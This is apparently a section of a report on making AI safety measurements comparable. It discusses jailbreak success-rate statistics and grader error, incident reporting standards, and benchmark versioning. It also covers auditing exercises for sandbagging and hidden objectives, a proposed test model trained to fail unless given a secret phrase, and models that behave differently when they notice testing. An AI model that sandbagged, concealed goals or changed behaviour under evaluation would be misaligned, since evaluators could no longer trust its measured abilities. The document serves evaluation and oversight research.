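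Together, the British, Japanese and industry reports are strong evidence that cyberattacks increased in autumn 2026, since their errors are unlikely to all point the same way. They do not show how large the increase was, and the fivefold rise in Japan cannot be compared with the doubling in the survey. The evidence for AI's role is mainly investigators' judgement in individual cases.

### How often do models refuse?

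Testers can avoid the problem of undetected misuse by sending harmful requests themselves and measuring how often the model complies, which researchers call the attack success rate. Unlike a count of banned accounts, this rate has a denominator, so it seems easy to compare.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many such comparisons are meaningless. Their first condition for a meaningful comparison is that the two rates measure comparable things. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better. Chouldechova and colleagues found comparisons of this kind in well-known studies of AI safeguards.

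In one comparison, a new way of getting round a model's safeguards succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The older method produced one final answer per request, while the new one produced 392, from which a separate program picked the most promising for grading. If a model has only a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The new method may still be better, but these figures are not enough to tell.

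Chouldechova and colleagues then took 160 requests from another study and gave them, unaltered, to a model that had looked relatively safe. That study had reported a 31% success rate for the same model and requests, with one try each. With 50 tries each and their own grader and settings, Chouldechova and colleagues got 83%, close to what the best specialised method had achieved in the original study.

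The requests also have to be harmful. One of the 160 was a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model can answer without breaking any sensible rule. The researchers judged that answering ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in the other seven. A model that answers most of these requests is not necessarily unsafe, and refusing them all may just make it unhelpful.

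The third problem is that the grader, usually another AI model, makes mistakes when deciding whether an answer is harmful. These mistakes affect the reported rate of harmful answers in the same way that laboratory errors affect the reported rate of resistance, so the same formula applies. In an example from the paper, two models each give harmful answers to half the requests, and the grader is right 80% of the time for both. The error rates below follow from the paper's figures.

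| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful answers | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers that the grader recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers that it counts as harmful | 16% | 30% |
| Reported rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B seems less safe only because the grader makes different mistakes on it. Developers of one test saw this problem with two kinds of grader, which often mistook a safe type of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask testers to check the grader separately for every model and publish the results.

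Their experiments used models from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the argument does not depend on the models' age. It also does not count against trying to break safeguards, because a single success proves that a weakness exists, and a developer can fix it without knowing any rate. Comparing a model before and after a fix is also reasonable if the requests, number of tries and grader stay the same and the fix does not change how often the grader errs.

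Many older papers do not state clearly how the researchers calculated their rates, and a later reader can recalculate them only if the researchers kept every answer. Similarly, an old result of "susceptible" (S) or "resistant" (R) is hard to reinterpret without the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC).

The amount of misuse depends on how many harmful requests a model receives as well as how often it refuses them, so even a perfect refusal test would not measure it. If one model complies with 1% of a million harmful requests and another with 10% of ten thousand, the first gives 10,000 harmful answers and the second gives 1,000, although the first has much better safeguards.

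### A common form for incidents

The OECD proposed a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, cover details such as what happened, when, who was harmed, how severely, and which AI system was involved. Countries and databases could keep their own rules and still exchange records. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase at Georgetown University have proposed combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from the public, because each would catch cases the others miss.

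A common form would help most with duplicate reports. If Microsoft, ThaiCERT and Anthropic had used the same case number for the hotel campaign, a database could have linked their reports without an editor having to notice the resemblance. Separate fields for the dates of attack and discovery would make Japan's October figures much easier to interpret.

Shared categories can still miss new kinds of misuse. Security companies already describe attacks using ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, and Guru and colleagues classified all 13,873 actions in their study with it. But ATT&CK has no code for an AI system that runs a whole attack by itself, which was the main feature of the Chinese campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. That campaign got the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, so comparing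 ATT&CK codes alone would not have shown that it was unusual.

Companies have good reason to be wary of sharing details, because a report can reveal who the victim was, expose trade secrets, show attackers how they were caught or provide evidence for a legal claim. California addresses this by exempting incident reports from its public records law and publishing only anonymous totals, the first of which are due in 2027. This should make companies more candid with the state, but outsiders will not be able to check whether an incident in California's total is the same one they have read about in a developer's report or that the EU has received under its own rules.

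The other objection is that reporting takes work. A developer with customers in Europe and California may have to describe the same event to two authorities, with different definitions and deadlines, while its staff are still trying to stop the attack. The OECD reduced the work by making 22 of its 29 fields optional, but companies will probably leave many of those blank, and a field that only some companies fill in is of little use for comparison. Requiring a few more basic facts, above all the unit and the two dates, would take a company minutes and make the totals far easier to interpret.

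A standard form cannot capture cases that nobody reports. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976, on a standard form and with protection for those who file them. It has received well over a million reports, but it warns users not to treat the number of reports about a problem as a measure of how often the problem occurs.

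## Which methods of resistance testing could make AI measurements comparable?

AI researchers who want comparable scores have borrowed mainly from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who took different exams. Bacteriologists have their own methods, and several also look useful for AI. The case for adopting them rests on analogy, so each one is worth checking against what happens when testers try something similar on models.

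### Keep the answers as well as the score

A laboratory that keeps its minimum inhibitory concentrations (MICs) can reinterpret them when a breakpoint changes. Similarly, an AI tester who keeps every question, the model's full answer and its score can reinterpret old results when the scoring criteria change.

CORE-Bench, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data, shows the benefit. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 78%. Nicholas Carlini, who ran the test, found that the automatic marking had wrongly failed the model on several tasks, sometimes over tiny rounding differences. The benchmark's creators checked those answers by hand and marked them correct. They also dropped one task that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online.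 These changes raised the score to 95%. Such faults had gone unnoticed while the best models scored about 20%, so a tester cannot know in advance which answers will be worth rereading.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and a public store for AI results. By May 2026, the store covered more than 22,000 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record lists who ran the test, how they accessed the model and which settings they used, and it can link to a file of all the questions and answers. The store keeps conflicting results side by side. For example, Meta's LLaMA 65B has MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because the testers used different programs to run the test.

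Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones, answer by answer. On one benchmark, the official answers from a model called Pythia were empty, so it had scored zero, while the rerun produced real but mostly wrong answers. On another, the two runs had used different questions because a software change had reordered the data. Comparing only the average scores would have shown a gap in each case but not its cause.

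Few testers publish this much. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them. The true gaps may be smaller, since some of the data were copied from leaderboards and a developer may have given its settings elsewhere.

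Publishing the questions also carries a risk that publishing an MIC does not, because developers may train new models on them. A tester can avoid this by numbering the questions and publishing only the numbers of those each model got right. Other researchers could then see where two testers disagree, but they could not re-mark the answers.

### Put the edition on the label

Sallam wants every S, I or R to be reported with the standard and year used to assign it. METR already labels its AI results this way. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a new edition with 228 tasks, up from 170.

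The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon is 16 times as long as GPT-4's in the old edition and 59 times as long in the new one. Someone who unknowingly compared GPT-4's old estimate with GPT-5's new one would find it 25 times as long. For models since 2023, the estimated time for the horizon to double fell from 165 days to 131.

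The label has to cover the calculation as well as the tasks. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* described a correction to how METR fitted curves to the results, with no change to the tasks. The old method had tended to make weak models look weaker and strong models look stronger.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, recommends version numbers that distinguish a new test design from a small addition or a bug fix. The guide comes from the network of AI safety institutes that ran the joint tests, which has been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Capability thresholds need version numbers too, because "below Anthropic's upper threshold" meant something different before and after the company's revision in May 2026.

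This is the cheapest of the methods, and I can see no good reason for any tester to leave it out.

Readers can learn from a label only that two results may differ. Measuring the difference requires running the old model on the new edition. METR did this for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

### A reference model that every tester runs

Laboratories everywhere test the same *E. coli* control strain to check their work. The AI counterpart would be an open-weight reference model with unchanging files, which every tester would run alongside each new model.

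Moonshot AI does something similar for companies that host its Kimi models. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts, and traces many complaints to wrong settings. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a check that sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the model's tool use with Moonshot's own results. A reference model for testers would check the whole test setup, not just the host.

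Suppose testers A and B give the same questions to a reference model and to a new model.

| | Tester A | Tester B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| New model | 84% | 72% | 12 points |

Without the first row, a reader would see two testers who disagree by 12 points about the new model. The reference model shows that B's scores generally come out lower. If the cause is a faulty host that loses one answer in seven from every model, B's scores are six sevenths of A's, and a simple formula puts them on A's scale:

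corrected score = B's score for the new model × (A's reference score ÷ B's reference score)

This gives 72 × 70 ÷ 60, or 84%, which is what A found. Adding the 10-point difference instead gives 82%, which is close. But with a much weaker reference model that scored 35% with A and 30% with B, adding the difference would give only 77%. A reference model about as able as the new one is therefore safer when nobody knows the cause of the gap.

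Suppose instead that B has a good host but sets a tight limit on the length of answers. The reference model writes short answers and scores 70% with both testers. The new model reasons at length, and B's limit cuts off a quarter of its answers, so it scores 84% with A and 63% with B. The reference model's matching scores don't show the fault, so the correction leaves the 63% unchanged. Bacteriologists have the same problem with test panels whose lowest ciprofloxacin concentration is too high for the control strain to show an error.

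### What happened on CORE-Bench

In a real example from CORE-Bench, the benchmark's team and Carlini ran the same four models with different scaffolds. The team used its own, CORE-Agent, and Carlini used Anthropic's Claude Code. The scores are from before the team corrected the marking.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
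| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |

With Sonnet 4 as the reference model, a tester who knew only Sonnet 4.5's CORE-Agent score would add 13.3 points and predict a score of 57.8% with Claude Code. The actual score was 62.2%, two tasks out of 45 higher, so the correction worked well.

For Opus 4.5, the same correction predicts 55.6%, which is 22 points too low. With Opus 4.1 as the reference, it predicts 33.3%, which is worse than no correction because it moves the score in the wrong direction.

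Chance explains some of this, since the leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard* lists a single run for each of these results and Opus 4.1's score fell by only four tasks. But Opus 4.5 gained 16 tasks, far too many for chance. The benchmark's team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions help weaker models and hinder stronger ones. In either case, testing an older model could not have revealed the effect.

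The effect also depends on the tasks and on the scaffold that Claude Code replaces. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Claude Code did no better than METR's own scaffold with the same model, Opus 4.5. A correction calculated on one benchmark may therefore be wrong for another.

Using several reference models helps make measurements comparable. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a method from educational testing that puts different sets of questions on one scale by having the same models answer each set. On CORE-Bench, the three older models changed by −9, +13 and +18 points, a spread wide enough to suggest that testers should not apply any single correction. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) notes that even with a group of reference models, estimates become poor when a new model is stronger or weaker than all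 of them.

Corrections also add noise. A score corrected by adding a difference depends on three measurements. If each has a standard error of 3 points, the corrected score has a standard error of √(3² + 3² + 3²), or 5.2 points. If both testers run the reference model nine times and average the results, the standard error of the corrected score falls to 3.3 points.

When a control strain gives an out-of-range result, bacteriologists look for the fault and repeat the test rather than adjust patients' results. AI testers would be wise to use reference models the same way, to detect faults rather than adjust scores. The International Network's guide recommends a check that takes less work, in which testers compare their first results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps. This can catch a faulty host, but a gap may also arise because the developer's own setup is unusual.

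### Blind panels

DTU sends laboratories strains whose resistance it already knows. In a similar exercise for AI, an organiser would prepare models with hidden properties and give them to testers without saying which model has which property.

Researchers have tried this on a small scale. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team examined ten models to find those that were deliberately underperforming, or "sandbagging". *AuditBench* (2026) recounts an earlier exercise in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective.

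Exercises this small can reveal weaknesses in a method but cannot measure how reliable it is. If a team classifies eight of ten models correctly, its long-run accuracy could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so it might have been guessing. DTU uses only six strains a year but gets precise results because about 900 laboratories test them. It can also send the same strain again because laboratories cannot recognize it from the swab, whereas a human team that has learned the answers for a set of AI models cannot take the same test twice.

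*AuditBench* avoids this problem by comparing automated tools, which can start afresh each time, on a range of prepared models. But the results apply to those tools and may be of little use for judging the staff of a government institute.

Finding hidden behaviour is also a different skill from measuring ability. To check how well testers measure ability, an organiser could train a model to fail certain tasks unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The organiser would know the model's full score and could see how much of it each tester recovered. This would come closest to DTU's exercise, although an artificial weakness may be easier or harder to overcome than a natural one.

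### A cut-off for change, apart from the one for action

An ECOFF marks a biological change, while a clinical breakpoint guides treatment. Patricia Simner of CLSI stressed in the ASM discussion that ECOFFs are based only on laboratory data and that no regulator has approved them for treating patients. Because the two values are separate, a committee can move the clinical breakpoint without altering the record of how bacteria have changed.

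AI developers mostly have only the cut-off for action. Google DeepMind's early-warning levels look similar to an ECOFF, but each one warns of a particular threshold and may have to change when that threshold changes.

The main obstacle is that AI models have no equivalent of a wild type. The MICs of a bacterial wild type stay much the same for decades, but developers design each model to be better than the last, so models don't form a stable cluster.

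A group of testers could instead choose a dated baseline. Suppose five open-weight models from 2025 score between 31% and 41% on a biology test, and repeated runs have a standard deviation of 3 points. A cut-off of 47%, two standard deviations above the best model's score, would pick out results that the 2025 models are unlikely to reach. A new model that scores 52% would be above the cut-off, regardless of its developer's policy on danger. A regulator could require closer study of models that score above 47% and use a separate threshold to decide on safeguards.

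All new models may soon pass 47%, and the cut-off would then stop distinguishing between the newest ones. The date on which each developer first passed it would remain comparable, and testers could add a 2026 baseline while keeping the old one. The choice of the five models is a more serious weakness, because a different five would give a different cut-off, whereas independent laboratories that measure a wild type find roughly the same cut-off.

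### One standard as the price of entry

EARS-Net accepts only results based on EUCAST breakpoints. No international group of AI testers has a comparable rule. The International Network's guide is advice that its members can ignore. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but two developers could meet that requirement with very different tests.

A strict rule on documentation would exclude most existing results. If Reuel and colleagues had dropped every result that lacked a basic setting, they would have kept 1,763 of their 50,461 combinations. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which puts scores from many benchmarks on a common scale, uses only scores with documented sources and settings. Batzner and colleagues instead accept incomplete records and show what is missing.

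EARS-Net encouraged the use of EUCAST for years before making it compulsory. The same order would suit AI, because a rule that excludes nearly everyone at the start gives developers no reason to join.

A standard can leave some choices to the tester. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to mark all models' answers in the same way, but allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to find the best a model can do. This is sensible because inconsistent marking makes any comparison doubtful, and identical prompts can put one model at a disadvantage, as CORE-Agent probably did with Opus 4.5.

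### Where the likeness fails

Unlike a bacterium, an AI model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. This is a serious problem for reference models, because an old model that never notices a test cannot show how a new one reacts when it does. The problem matters most in tests of behavior and less in tests of knowledge, unless the model has a reason to hide what it knows. Testers can measure part of the effect by giving a model the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, but even if the results match, the model may still have noticed a sign that the testers overlooked. In its guide, the International Network asks testers to report any model that writes that it is being tested, and warns that a model may notice without writing so.

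Unlike control strains, test questions also become less useful over time. Secret questions stay useful for longer, and testers are using more of them. CORE-Bench's creators held back a second set of papers until an agent passed 80% on the first. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, started a programme that tests models on data hidden from their developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy conflicts with publishing raw results, but testers can reduce the conflict by releasing the questions and answers once they retire a test.

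A third difference is that a model's score depends on how hard the tester tries. Testers improve a score by adjusting prompts and settings, but if they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, the setup may suit only those questions. The International Network's guide therefore suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions to make adjustments and keeping the rest for the final score.

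EUCAST has separate categories for bacteria that are susceptible at standard exposure to a drug and those that are susceptible only at increased exposure. AI testers could likewise report one score with a standard setup and one with the best setup they can build. The analogy is imperfect because side effects set a maximum dose, but nobody knows the most that a better scaffold could get out of a model. The higher score is therefore only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

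Access is harder to solve. A laboratory can freeze an isolate and test it again in twenty years, while a tester of a closed model depends on the developer, which can change or withdraw the model. METR measured two OpenAI models for its new edition on its old software because the models were withdrawn before METR had moved to the new software. Open-weight models avoid this problem, so they are the obvious choice for a reference panel, but they trail the best closed models by months. Developers could make it possible to include closed models in the panel by keeping old versions available to approved testers.

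Finally, developers replace models within months, whereas EUCAST needed about eight years to harmonise Europe's breakpoints. An AI committee working at that speed would finish long after its tests had become too easy. Even METR has trouble keeping up. People have attempted only five of its 31 longest tasks, and METR estimates how long the others would take them. Such rapid change is a strong argument against fixed test sets and fixed scores, but a much weaker one against rules for labels and records, which apply to any model.

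### Who writes the standards for AI tests?

NIST has been the most active body. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to running language-model benchmarks. A companion report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, shows how to separate the sources of variation in a score and estimate how difficult each question is. Testers could use these methods to see how much of a gap between scores comes from the questions and how much from the models.

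ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a different approach in another NIST draft, from August 2026, in which organisations build their own assessments instead of relying on one test for all. This would help a hospital find out whether a chatbot suits its patients, but the hospital's results would be hard to compare with another's.

The international guide of July 2026 builds on NIST's first draft. Members of the network reached a preliminary consensus at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. NIST (2026) said that this consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts and that CAISI would use the network to advocate for US interests. The guide does not cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, the areas where testers' figures differ most.

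The organisations that write standards for AI differ in who decides and who pays:

| Body | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | The agency, after public comment | US taxpayers |
| International Network | Government bodies from its ten members | Their governments |
| ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies | National standards bodies, by vote | Members' fees and sales of standards |
| CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts | National standards bodies, by weighted vote | Mainly members' fees, with some EU money |
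| MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks | Its member organisations | Mainly members' fees |

Europe's standards bodies have the strongest legal role because a company that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted can presume that it meets the matching part of the AI Act. But those standards mainly cover high-risk uses such as recruitment, while the Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models.

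Every Eval Ever is governed more loosely. About 150 researchers and practitioners commented on its format, anyone can propose a change, and a small group of maintainers makes the final decisions. Like CLSI, it works openly and welcomes industry, but it cannot require developers to use the format.
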